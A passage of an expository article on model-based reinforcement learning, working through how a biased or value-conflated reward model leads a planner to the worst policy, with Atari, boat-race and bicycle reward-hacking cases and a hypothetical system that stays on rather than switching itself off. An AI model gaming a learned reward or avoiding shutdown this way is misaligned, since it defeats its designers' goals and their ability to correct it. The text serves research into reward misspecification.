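# Transition models and reward models in model-based reinforcement learning, and how a biased reward model misdirects planning

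## Transition models, reward models and planners

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward at each step, and learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent chooses actions by predicting their consequences with two learned models. The transition model estimates how likely each next state of the environment is, given the current state and the agent's action. The reward model estimates how much reward a state, or an action in a state, brings. A planner then searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, using the transition model to generate possible futures and the reward model to score them.

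If the transition model is wrong, the plan may not do what the planner predicted. If the reward model is wrong, the plan can go exactly as predicted and still produce an outcome the designer didn't want, and a capable planner can then do more harm than a weak one. The amount of harm depends on which states the reward model gets wrong and how much time the agent can spend in them. A two-state problem is small enough to work this out by hand.

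### A chain with rewards and no choices

A Markov reward process is the simplest model in the theory and has no agent. It consists of a set of states, a fixed probability of moving from each state to each other state, a reward for each state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that shrinks later rewards. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state.

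Suppose a process has two states, A and B. Each step in A gives a reward of 1, and each step in B gives 0. From A, the process stays in A with probability 0.9 and moves to B with probability 0.1. From B, it moves to A or stays in B with equal probability. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward one step away is weighted by 0.9, a reward two steps away by 0.81, and so on. In course slides, Duke University (2026) describes a discount factor of 0.9 as equivalent to a 10% chance at every step that the game ends. Under that interpretation, the process lasts ten steps on average.

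The value of a state is the expected total of discounted rewards from that state onwards, including its own. McIlraith and Valenzano (2016), in *An Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, split it into the reward now plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next. This is the Bellman equation, and with one entry per state it reads

$$V = R + \gamma P V$$

where $V$ is the column of values, $R$ the column of rewards and $P$ the table of transition probabilities. For the two states it amounts to

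$$V(A) = 1 + 0.9\,[0.9\,V(A) + 0.1\,V(B)]$$
$$V(B) = 0 + 0.9\,[0.5\,V(A) + 0.5\,V(B)]$$

The second line gives V(B) as about 0.818 times V(A). Substituting that into the first gives V(A) ≈ 8.59, and so V(B) ≈ 7.03. B has a reward of zero, so its value comes entirely from the time the process will later spend in A.

Collecting the terms in $V$ on one side solves any such process at once:

$$V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} R$$

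Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse exists whenever γ is below 1, because no eigenvalue of $P$ exceeds 1 in size. No eigenvalue of $\gamma P$ can then exceed γ in size, so $I - \gamma P$ cannot have an eigenvalue of zero (*Markov Reward Processes*, lecture slides from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute). McIlraith and Valenzano note that the computation required for the direct solution grows with the cube of the number of states, so larger problems need methods that approximate the answer iteratively.

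### Adding actions

A reward process has no actions, so a planner has nothing to choose. A Markov decision process adds actions, so the probabilities of the next state depend on both the current state and the agent's action, and the reward may too. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

Fixing a policy takes the choices out again. Average the transition probabilities over the actions the policy would take in each state, do the same with the rewards, and the result is an ordinary Markov reward process with its own $P_\pi$ and $R_\pi$ (the subscript π marks the policy). Its values follow from the same formula:

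$$V_\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R_\pi$$

So planning amounts to comparing reward processes, one for each policy, and picking the best. Real planners usually solve this problem without going through every policy.

In an extended version of the example, the agent has a choice in B but not in A. It can *try*, which moves it to A with probability 0.5 as before, or *stay*, which always keeps it in B. Policy 1 always tries, which reproduces the chain above. Policy 2 always stays, and its value from B is 0 because B gives no reward and the agent never leaves. With correct models, any competent planner picks policy 1.

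The theory dates from the 1950s. Ronald Howard (2002) recalled writing a thesis in 1957 without knowing of Richard Bellman's ideas on policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and improves it. Howard published the book *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* in 1960.

### What each model contributes

An agent in an unfamiliar environment knows neither $P$ nor $R$, and plans with estimates of both. The formula for $V$ shows how the two estimates divide the work. The transition model fixes the inverse matrix, and the reward model fixes the column that multiplies it. For policy 1 the inverse matrix is

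$$(I - \gamma P)^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 8.59 & 1.41 \\ 7.03 & 2.97 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each entry is an occupancy, the discounted number of steps the agent spends in the column's state after starting in the row's state. Starting from B, the agent spends 7.03 discounted steps in A and 2.97 in B. Each row adds up to 10, the average length of the game under the interpretation above. In *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) multiply occupancies by 1 − γ so that they sum to 1. By this measure, an agent that starts in B spends about 30% of its discounted time there.

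Value is therefore occupancy times reward, summed over states. The transition model predicts how much time the agent will spend in each state, and the reward model estimates the reward for being there.

Suppose now that the reward model scores B at some number $b$ when the truth is 0, while everything else is correct. The predicted value from B under policy 1 becomes 7.03 + 2.97*b*, and from A it becomes 8.59 + 1.41*b*. The error in the reward enters the value multiplied by the occupancy of the state where the error sits. The general statement, with hats for estimates and the policy held fixed, is

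$$\hat V - V = (I - \gamma P)^{-1} (\hat R - R)$$

A reward error in a state that the policy never reaches does not affect the policy's estimated return. If the agent spends all its time in the misjudged state, the estimated return is off by 1/(1 − γ) times the error, a factor of 10 here.

Errors in the transition model have more complicated effects than reward errors, because a wrong prediction about one step puts the agent in the wrong state for all later steps. Wei and colleagues bound the gap between a policy's predicted return (its discounted total of rewards) and its actual return. One term grows with the transition model's error and has (1 − γ) squared in the denominator, so a long horizon amplifies transition errors more than reward errors. Another term grows with the distance between the policy under evaluation and the policy that gathered the data. The guarantee is therefore weaker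 for policies very different from the one that gathered the data, and planners search for different policies.

### Agents with and without models

Many reinforcement learning methods don't use a planner. Model-free methods learn a policy or a set of values directly from experienced rewards, without estimating transition probabilities. According to Wei and colleagues, the advantages of model-based methods include needing less real experience and being able to plan for changing goals. However, their plans are vulnerable to errors in the models.

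Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, combines the two approaches. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* applies the same learning rule to real steps and to hypothetical steps from a learned world model. The test maze had 6 by 9 cells and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Without hypothetical steps, each trip through the maze added one step to the useful part of the policy. With 100 hypothetical steps for every real one, the system had generally found the best route by its fourth trip.

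Sutton also made the world model out of date by closing the short route after 1,000 steps and opening a longer one. Two of the three Dyna systems reliably found the longer route after about 800 more steps. In this case the outdated plan leads the agent to the blocked passage, where experience can correct the model. In a second test, a shortcut opened and the old route stayed open. Only one system ever used the shortcut, the one with a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time. The other two could keep following the old route indefinitely without finding evidence that their model was wrong.

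The agent therefore tends to discover errors that make the planner too optimistic about a route, provided that it then observes what really happened. This is usually a fair assumption for transitions, because the agent can see where it ends up. The assumption is much less reliable for rewards, and explaining why requires distinguishing four quantities that often share the same name.

The *true reward* expresses what the designer wants and is the standard for judging the agent's behaviour. In the example, it is 1 in A and 0 in B. The agent may never observe it. The agent instead observes a *received reward signal*, such as a sensor reading, a game score or a person's rating, which can differ from the true reward even when every instrument works. For example, RPI's slides model a lecturer's working day as a Markov reward process. The highest-reward routine over any finite stretch alternates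 between teaching and the pub, so the lecturer never makes any lecture slides, yet the routine gives a reward of 4.5 for every two steps.

The *reward model* is the agent's estimate of reward, typically learned from such signals. A planner needs this estimate because most of the futures it compares never happen and so never produce a signal. *Value* includes expected future rewards: B has a reward of 0 but a value of 7.03. People who rate B highly because it leads to A are rating its value. A reward model that learns those ratings as rewards contains the error that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) call conflation in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*.

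In the maze, the agent received the true reward. Suppose instead that its sensor reads 1.2 at every step in B. Staying there to collect more readings only confirms the error. If the designers train the reward model beforehand and then freeze it, as they might with a model of human ratings, the agent gets no readings to learn from. A model-free agent, which has no planner, can still learn the same behaviour from the same faulty signal by trial and error.

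### What the planner does with the error

So far the error in B has only distorted a prediction. Let the planner choose between the two policies, with a correct transition model, a correct score of 1 for A, and a score of $b$ for B. Starting from B, policy 1 has a predicted value of 7.03 + 2.97*b*. Staying in B for ever has a predicted value of $b + 0.9b + 0.81b + \dots$, which comes to 10*b*. Staying wins when

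$$10b > 7.03 + 2.97b$$

that is, once $b$ exceeds 1. The round number is no accident. Occupancies add up to ten under either policy, so a switch from trying to staying swaps 7.03 steps in A for 7.03 steps in B. The swap looks worthwhile as soon as the reward model scores B above A.

At $b$ = 0.99, the reward model's error about B raises the predicted value of policy 1 from B to 9.97, about 42% above the true value of 7.03. The agent still acts optimally because policy 1 has the highest predicted value. At $b$ = 1.01, the reward model is only slightly less accurate, but staying in B now has a predicted value of 10.10, compared with 10.03 for policy 1. The planner switches to staying for a predicted gain of 0.07, and the true value from B falls from 7.03 to 0. The true value from A falls from 8.59 to 5.26 because the agent eventually slips into B and never leaves.

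The bias changes no choices below the threshold, but above it the planner makes the agent spend more time in the overvalued state. B's occupancy jumps from 2.97 to 10, and the multiplier on the error jumps with it. Average accuracy is a poor indicator of which side of the threshold an agent is on. The survey by Wei and colleagues reports a similar pattern for transition models, whose predictive accuracy often does not track the agent's return.

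The example also shows what a better planner does. Here $b$ is 1.2, and an added intermediate policy tosses a fair coin in B to choose between trying and staying. All figures are for an agent that starts in B.

| Behaviour in B | Discounted steps in A | Discounted steps in B | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always try | 7.03 | 2.97 | 10.59 | 7.03 |
| Toss a coin | 5.42 | 4.58 | 10.92 | 5.42 |
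| Always stay | 0 | 10 | 12.00 | 0 |

A planner with a weak search might start from the first policy, find the second and stop. A more thorough search reaches the third. Each step raises the predicted value but lowers the true value. With $b$ at 0.5, the predicted values are 8.52, 7.71 and 5, which reverses the order, so a thorough search settles on the policy with the highest true value. Better planning does harm here only when the error is large enough to change which policy ranks first.

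The transition model did not cause this failure, since it correctly predicted that the agent would stay in B for ever. Model exploitation is a separate fault, in which the planner chooses a policy because the transition model mispredicts the outcome of that policy.

### When a constant error is harmless

Some reward errors have no effect on behaviour, however large they are. Suppose the reward model overrates every state by the same amount $c$. In a task that never ends, occupancies total 10 under every policy, so the error adds $10c$ to the value of every state. The value predictions are all wrong, but the ranking of policies doesn't change. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also preserves the ranking. Marklund and colleagues, who judge policies by average reward per step, define conflation so that it disregards any shift or positive rescaling of the estimated reward.

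This is why the threshold in the example concerns the *difference* between the scores of A and B. In an endless task, a rater's leniency does no harm if it applies equally to everything, but leniency about B alone can misdirect the planner.

In tasks that can end, however, adding a constant to every reward can change the planner's choice, because policies that last longer collect the constant more times. Suppose the agent has a third action in B, *quit*, which collects B's reward once and ends the run. Under the true rewards, quitting is worth 0 and trying is worth 7.03. If every reward is lowered by 1, A's reward becomes 0 and B's becomes −1. Trying is then worth 7.03 − 10, or −2.97, while quitting is worth −1, so the planner quits. The planner switches to quitting when the constant falls below about −0.78.

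A positive constant has the opposite effect. If a task gives a reward of 1 on completion, ends there, and gives nothing for waiting, the best policy is to finish at once. Adding 0.2 to every step's reward, including the last, raises the return from finishing at once to 1.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, it also raises the return from waiting forever to 2, so the agent never finishes.

### Systematic bias and random error

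More data of the same kind reduces random error, which varies from sample to sample and averages out. It does not remove systematic bias, which skews estimates in the same direction for a whole class of states.

Suppose the agent knows that A's reward is 1 and must estimate B's reward by averaging readings. Each reading is the true reward, 0, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. After one reading, the estimate has about a 16% probability of exceeding 1, which makes the planner wrongly stay. The probability falls to about 2% with four readings and about 3 in 100,000 with sixteen.

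If every reading of B is instead biased upwards by 1.2, with the same noise, the estimate exceeds 1 with a probability of about 58% after one reading and about 98% after a hundred. The extra data makes the estimate more precise and the wrong choice nearly certain. A miscalibrated sensor could produce this bias, and so could raters who share a taste. It can also come from the learning method itself. Wei and colleagues point out that in complex environments a transition model's error may not shrink to zero even with infinite data, because the model may lack the capacity to represent the environment or may have the wrong form. The same holds for a reward model that is too simple to distinguish two kinds of state.

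Random error can also mislead a planner that has many options, because a search for the highest score favours options whose scores the noise has raised. If we replace B with a hundred states, all truly worth 0, and the agent could stay in any of them for ever, then with one reading of each state the highest reading will be about 2.5 on average. That is well above A's score of 1, so the planner will head for that state. More data does help here, though. With a hundred readings of each state, the highest of the hundred estimates will be about 0.25 on average, and the planner will go back to A.

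## A three-state problem in which a slightly biased reward model selects the worst policy

In the two-state example, the planner went wrong only when the reward model scored the worthless state above the good one, an error large enough that a developer might notice it. Marklund and colleagues built a three-state problem in which a smaller error has a worse effect. Even when the reward model scores the best state a hundred times higher than the worst, the planner can still pick the policy with the lowest true reward.

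The error they study is conflation, which means confusing a state's reward with its value. In their everyday example, an AI assistant learns Alice's tastes from her choices, and Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, health is her terminal goal, which she wants for its own sake, and eating vegetables is an instrumental goal, a means to it. A helpful assistant would then look for healthier ice cream, but an assistant that thinks she enjoys vegetables will keep serving them.

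### Three states and two actions

The agent spends most of its time in a *common state*, where the reward is 0. From there it can reach the *instrumental goal*, where the reward is −1, and then the *terminal goal*, where the reward is a large number M. The action *stay* keeps the agent in the common state or at the instrumental goal. The action *move* takes it from the common state to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε at each step, and from the instrumental goal to the terminal goal with certainty. From the terminal goal, the agent always returns to the common state.

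A policy's score is its average reward per step over an endless run, without discounting, so the long-run fraction of time the policy spends in each state replaces discounted occupancy.

Suppose M = 20 and ε = 0.01. The right policy always moves, and its round trip lasts 102 steps on average: 100 in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. Each trip earns 20 − 1 = 19, so the policy averages 19/102, or about 0.19 per step. An agent that never leaves the common state averages 0. An agent that goes to the instrumental goal and stays there averages −1, the worst possible average, because −1 is the lowest reward in the problem.

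Now let the reward model be correct about the other two states but score the instrumental goal at $b$. Staying there has a predicted average of $b$. The round trip has a predicted average of $(b + 20)/102$. Staying wins when

$$101\,b > 20$$

that is, once $b$ exceeds about 0.198. The threshold is so low because the agent can't remain at the terminal goal. A reward of 20 once every 102 steps comes to less than 0.2 per step, whereas the agent can collect the instrumental goal's score at every step. The error at the instrumental goal has a weight of 1/102 in the predicted average of the right policy and a weight of 1 in that of the worst one.

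### The degree of conflation

The reward model gives a score of 0.198 to a state whose reward is −1 because it mixes a little value into its estimate of the reward.

With no discounting, total future reward is infinite, so Marklund and colleagues use *relative value*, which is the expected sum of future rewards under the best policy after subtracting that policy's average reward from each reward. Only differences between states matter, so the common state can have a relative value of 0. The instrumental goal then has a relative value of 18.63, because an agent there has skipped a wait of 100 steps, each worth 0.186 on average. The terminal goal has a relative value of 19.81, so the instrumental goal is nearly as valuable, although it has the lowest reward in the problem.

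A learned reward $\hat r$ conflates the true reward $r$ with the value $V_*$ to degree β, a number above 0 and at most 1, if

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

for some positive number $c$ and some constant $k$, which allow for harmless rescaling and shifting. At β = 1 the reward model has learned value and nothing else.

With $c = 1$ and $k = 0$, the instrumental goal's score is −1 + 19.63β, and the terminal goal's score hardly changes. Staying becomes the better-scoring policy when β reaches about 0.061, or roughly 6% conflation.

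| Degree of conflation | Score of the instrumental goal, and predicted average from staying there | Predicted average from always moving | True average of the policy the planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| 5% | −0.019 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| 6% | 0.178 | 0.198 | 0.186 |
| 7% | 0.374 | 0.200 | −1 |
| 100% | 18.63 | 0.377 | −1 |

Between 6% and 7%, the scores change by less than 0.2 and the planner goes from the best policy to the worst.

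At 7%, a more short-sighted planner would do better. Suppose it adds up the scores of only the present state and the next one, and replans at every step. At the instrumental goal, moving scores 0.37 + 19.99 and staying scores 0.37 + 0.37, so it moves. It also moves from the common state, which has the lower score, so its true average is 0.19. If it looks one step further ahead, it finds that staying once and then moving scores higher, because it collects 0.37 twice before the 19.99. So it stays, replans, finds the same plan again and never leaves.

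The threshold depends on the environment. When ε is small and M is large, it is close to ε + 1/M, which here is 1% + 5% = 6%. The planner is more sensitive to conflation when the terminal goal is harder to revisit and worth more. With M = 200 and the same ε, the threshold is about 1.5%. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the values used for the paper's diagram, it is about 12.6%.

### Theorem 1 and its geometry

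Theorem 1 generalises this calculation. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is optimal under the conflated reward has a true average of −1. No degree of conflation is therefore safe in all environments of this form, although a small degree can be harmless in a particular one. At M = 20 and ε = 0.01, for example, a conflation of 5% does no harm.

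The proof uses generous margins, requiring ε to be below a third of the degree of conflation and M to be above 9 divided by the square of that degree. For a conflation of 6.1%, M would have to exceed about 2,400, so the proof does not cover the case M = 20. The 6% threshold comes instead from comparing the two averages directly.

The result also has a geometric explanation. Each policy corresponds to a point that records the fractions of time the agent spends in the three states. All conceivable combinations of these fractions fill a triangle with the common state at the bottom left, the instrumental goal at the bottom right and the terminal goal at the top. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the agent can reach only a thin sliver along the bottom of this triangle, because it can spend at most 1/102 of its time at the terminal goal. The sliver's three corners are the policies of staying for ever in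 the common state, staying for ever at the instrumental goal, and making the round trip, which lies just above the triangle's bottom left corner.

In this picture, a reward function is a direction, and the planner picks the point of the sliver furthest in that direction. When M is large, the true reward points almost straight up, so the planner picks the round trip. The upper edge of the sliver, from the round trip to the instrumental goal, is almost flat, so its perpendicular also points almost straight up. If a reward points to the right of that perpendicular, the planner picks the instrumental goal instead. Value points far to the right because it is nearly as high at the instrumental goal as at the terminal goal. Mixing a small amount of value into the learned reward is therefore enough to make the planner pick the instrumental goal.

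### How choices between clips turn value into reward

Designers who can't write down a reward function often learn one from people's choices. In the method that Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The standard model of that choice gives the probability of picking clip $h$ over clip $h'$ as

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_{h} r - \sum_{h'} r\Big)$$

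Each sum adds the rewards within a clip, and the logistic function σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices.

This model assumes that people count only the reward already earned in the clip. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, use chess to show why this assumption is odd. A player who cares only about winning will prefer a clip that ends with capturing the opponent's queen to one that doesn't, even though neither clip contains a win. They propose that people instead judge a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the reward so far plus the value they attach to the clip's final state.

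Suppose people do choose this way while the learning method makes the standard assumption. Theorem 2 in the paper on means and ends shows that the method learns value alone if both clips in a pair start in the same state and last a single step, the comparisons link all the states directly or through other states, the reward model can give each state its own score, and there are unlimited choices to learn from. The reward of the shared starting state cancels, so only the values of the two end states affect the choice. The method has no separate term for value, so it fits the choices by giving the end states scores that differ by exactly as much as their values do. The learned reward then equals value up to a constant, which is a conflation of 100%.

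In the three-state problem, one pair of clips might show the agent staying at the instrumental goal and moving on from it. The end states differ in value by 1.19, so people prefer moving on about 77% of the time. Another pair might show the agent staying in the common state and escaping to the instrumental goal. Those end states differ by 18.63, and practically everyone prefers the escape. The resulting scores are 0 for the common state, 18.63 for the instrumental goal and 19.81 for the terminal goal. They correctly rank the terminal goal highest and predict people's choices perfectly. But the planner stays at the instrumental goal, because it can collect 18.63 at every step there, compared with an average of 0.38 per step for the round trip.

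No one could measure a gap of 18.63 from a real dataset, because people would make the less likely choice only about once in a hundred million comparisons. The failure doesn't depend on that precision. If the gap between the terminal and instrumental goals stays at 1.19, the planner chooses to stay as soon as the instrumental goal scores 0.012 above the common state.

By Theorem 3, the failure occurs for every ε between 0 and 1, as long as M exceeds a bound that is about 1.01 when ε is 0.01. The round trip is only worth making if M exceeds 1, so full conflation misleads the planner in almost every version of the problem where the trip is worthwhile. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value, and Marklund and colleagues expect the same failure but don't prove it.

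The theorems don't establish whether people choose by bootstrapped return. Bradley Knox and colleagues compared models of human choice in 2022 and found that regret, meaning how far behaviour falls short of the best available, predicts people's choices better than summed reward does, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that people judge an unfinished clip by imagining how it will continue. This is evidence against the standard assumption that people choose by summed reward, but it doesn't show that they choose by bootstrapped return instead. The difference matters because a reward model that has learned negative regret can keep the best policy optimal where one that has learned value would not.

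### The agent on the ladder

The best-known case resembling the three-state problem is in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). The researchers trained agents on nine video games without access to the score. The agents started from human demonstrations. The researchers then trained a neural network as the reward model, using up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds, with new comparisons added throughout training. In a separate test, they froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents against them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the reward model's estimate of the agent's performance rose while the game score collapsed.

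Marklund and colleagues interpret two of these failures using video footage. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key it needs to complete the level, but it climbs to the top rung and stays there. They say that completing the level ends the game, so the agent can't return to the terminal goal, but it can stay on the ladder indefinitely. The learned reward is high as the agent climbs, which they take as a sign of conflation. In Private Eye, the agent paces left and right beneath a window where a suspect is hiding, and sometimes jumps at the suspect and misses. They see the pacing as a similar failure but consider the apparent reward for almost catching the suspect a separate fault.

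The ladder is weaker evidence about human choices than it seems. In these experiments, a program made most of the comparisons by choosing the clip with the higher game score. The frozen models came from the best of several runs, and the human-labelled experiments had only one run per setting, so the program almost certainly supplied the labels. (Van Roy (2025) attributes the ladder failure to human choices and to the earlier work of Christiano and colleagues in his lecture notes, *Reward Learning*.) A program that counts points within a clip does not anticipate what happens next. Ibarz and colleagues blame imprecise timing, because the reward models matched the true score less closely over short intervals and the agents exploited the mismatch. A reward model that credits the moments before a point is scored makes the same kind of error as conflation, but human anticipation would not be the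 cause.

Their experiments with human raters are more direct evidence. The raters were contractors told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. In Pong and Breakout, they gave hitting the ball, which is a means to scoring, priority over scoring itself, so the agent would sometimes drop the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. The raters also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This produced what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent got trapped in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. In Beamrider, however, human labels worked better than the program's, probably because the raters rewarded useful intermediate steps.

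Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. When raters kept providing comparisons, they could mark down an exploit once it became common. Continued comparisons would not fix the problem under the conditions of Theorem 2, which already assumes unlimited comparisons that link every state. Longer clips might help, because a clip with a hundred steps at the instrumental goal contains a true reward of −100, and people who care about reward would reject it.

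### Where else conflation could do this

The worst-policy results all concern one small problem. Marklund and colleagues conjecture that, more generally, two features of an environment make planners sensitive to conflation: the agent can't often visit some states with high reward, and it can often visit other states with high value but well-below-average reward. They leave a general theorem and empirical tests to future work. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real reward models, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

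Whether conflating reward with value changes the policy depends on the environment. In the two-state example, the good state A has both the higher reward and the higher value, so A scores above B under every mixture of the two, and the planner finds the right policy even at 100% conflation. The agent can also stay in A for ten steps at a time on average, whereas it leaves the terminal goal at once.

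A hypothetical AI therapist would have both of the risky features. Exposure therapy for obsessive compulsive disorder asks patients to resist a compulsion for a minute or so at first, then for increasingly long periods. If a reward model learns from choices between transcripts of professional sessions, it will probably reward short abstentions because they lead towards a cure. But a cured patient stops coming, so the reward ends. The highest-scoring policy might therefore be to keep prompting short abstentions without ever building up to longer ones. Similarly, if designers want a system to switch itself off and the reward model rewards steps towards that, the system may score best by staying on and repeating the steps.

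Developers would probably notice a therapist whose patients never improve, and could correct that reward. Marklund and colleagues accept this but worry that the system would then pursue another instrumental goal that needs its own correction.

Reward functions written by hand have had this problem for decades. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to steer a bicycle and rewarded it for getting closer to a goal. The agent learned to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting reward without arriving. In a boat-racing game that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described in 2016, the agent earned reward by hitting targets along the course, and it drove in circles hitting the same ones instead of finishing the lap. Designers are drawn to such rewards because they speed up learning, and there are ways to reward progress without changing which policy is best.

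### Learning goals and beliefs separately

Marklund and Van Roy had already proposed a remedy in 2024. Their method fits two functions to people's choices, one for reward and one for the value people attach to the end of a clip. The planner then uses the reward function and discards the value function.

Their Alignment Theorem gives conditions under which this works. Some reward function must capture the person's preferences between whole futures. The person must also prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after the first to the future they imagine after the second. They may be wrong about how the agent will behave or how the environment works, provided that the influence of the clip's last state eventually fades in the future they imagine. Then at least one pair of reward and value functions reproduces the person's choices, and the reward function in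 every such pair expresses what the person wants.

The researchers tested the method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, which made the other corners seem valuable. The two made different choices, yet the method recovered the same reward function from both. The method needed about 15,000 choices to bring the typical error down to 0.1, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1. When the researchers magnified the value function, so that beliefs about the future weighed more heavily in each choice, learning slowed considerably.

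Clips that end in the same state speed it up again, because the end state's value cancels and the choice depends only on reward. Reward cancels in all of the one-step comparisons in Theorem 2, so a better model of human choice can't recover the reward function from them. Developers who want to avoid conflation therefore also have to choose suitable clips.

It is also unclear whether the method would be accurate enough. True rewards in the three-state problem range from −1 to 20, so an error of 0.1 on the grid's scale corresponds to an error of 2.1. Raising the instrumental goal's score by only 1.2 makes the planner choose the worst policy. But the grid error is an average over states, so the error at one crucial state could be smaller or larger.

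The simulated people chose exactly as the method assumes. If real people judge clips by regret and have mistaken beliefs about the environment, the method can still learn the wrong reward function. It does work for people who count only the reward in the clip, as the standard assumption holds, because this is equivalent to using a value function that is zero everywhere.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, use a similar model of choice but no reward model. They assume that people score a clip by its reward so far plus a rough estimate of the reward the current policy will get afterwards, and they use people's choices between clips to improve the policy directly. In their analysis, errors in people's estimates of the future matter most when clips are short, while long clips leave fewer comparisons for the same viewing time, so an intermediate length works best. In each of three simulated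 robot tasks, their method outperformed the other methods without a reward model that they tested at the longest time horizon. The preferences were also simulated, using the robot's actual later rewards in place of a person's estimate.

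## A robot moved to a changed environment: which reward definitions still work

When an agent moves to a new environment, its old transition model may be wrong, but its designer usually wants the same thing as before. A model-based agent can therefore keep its reward model, relearn the transition model and plan again. An agent that has only a policy will repeat the old actions whether or not they still work. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give this as the reason for inferring people's rewards instead of copying their behaviour, since designers may not know which environment the agent will have to act in.

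Suppose someone rewires the controls in the two-state example. In B, the *try* button now keeps the agent in B, and the *stay* button moves it to A half the time. A reward model that scores A at 1 and B at 0 still works. Once the agent has pressed each button enough times to correct its transition model, the planner switches to *stay* and the value of B is 7.03 again.

Suppose the reward model had instead given one point for pressing *try* in B and nothing for anything else. In the old environment, this would have produced the same behaviour. In the new one, the planner stays in B and presses *try* forever. The reward model has to describe the goal, not the old route to it, and good behaviour in the old environment doesn't show which it has learned.

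### A maze with a moved wall and an ant with disabled legs

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour, so it faces this ambiguity. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) proposes a method, AIRL, that tries to separate the expert's goal from the route the expert took to reach it.

AIRL trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, while the agent learns to produce steps that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. The classifier estimates the probability that a step came from the expert as

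$$D = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a|s)}$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next state and π(a|s) the agent's own probability of taking that action. Once the agent behaves like the expert, the classifier can only guess, so $D$ is one half everywhere and $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking the action. AIRL assumes an expert who picks better actions with exponentially higher probability. Under that assumption, the logarithm is the action's *advantage*, which is the value of taking the action and behaving well afterwards, minus the value of the state.

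An advantage tells the agent what the expert would do in each state, which is the route again. Fu and colleagues therefore split $f$ into two learned parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The agent takes only $g$ to the new environment. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, $g$ recovers the true reward and $h$ recovers the value function, each up to a constant. For comparison, the researchers trained versions in which $g$ could depend on the action.

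The researchers tested the method on two simulated tasks. In the first, a point has to reach a target in a small maze. During training it must go left around a wall, and at test time that route is blocked and it must go right. In the second, a four-legged robot called an ant learns to run forwards, and the researchers then disable and shrink two front legs. In both tests the agent kept the learned reward and retrained its policy by trial and error. It had no transition model to plan with, but a planner would also need a reward that still works after the environment changes.

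| What the agent took to the changed environment | Score in the maze | Score of the disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy copied from the expert | −29.9 | −58.8 |

Higher scores are better, and each is the average of five runs. In the maze, the state-only reward scored almost as well as the true reward. The state-action reward scored slightly worse than reusing the copied policy. Fu and colleagues report that this reward encouraged the agent to take the old path, which was now blocked.

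The ant with the state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled on its two hind legs. The expert, an intact ant, had run sideways, so the agent can't have copied this gait. The agent still scored less than half of what the same training algorithm achieved with the true reward, so the learned reward was probably much less accurate here than in the maze.

A state-only reward also doesn't help if the method can't learn the task. GAN-GCL, an older method, scored between −40 and −45 in both tests with either kind of reward, and it had trouble even in the original environments. Restricting the reward to states can lower scores, too. On Half-Cheetah, a standard running task with no change of environment, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one. This may be because a state-only reward can't penalize effort or anything else that depends on the action.

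### Why potential-based shaping is safe

The theory behind AIRL's second part, $h$, comes from work on *shaping*, which means giving an agent extra rewards to guide its learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer uses a potential Φ, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra

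$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole run, the discounted extras are

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

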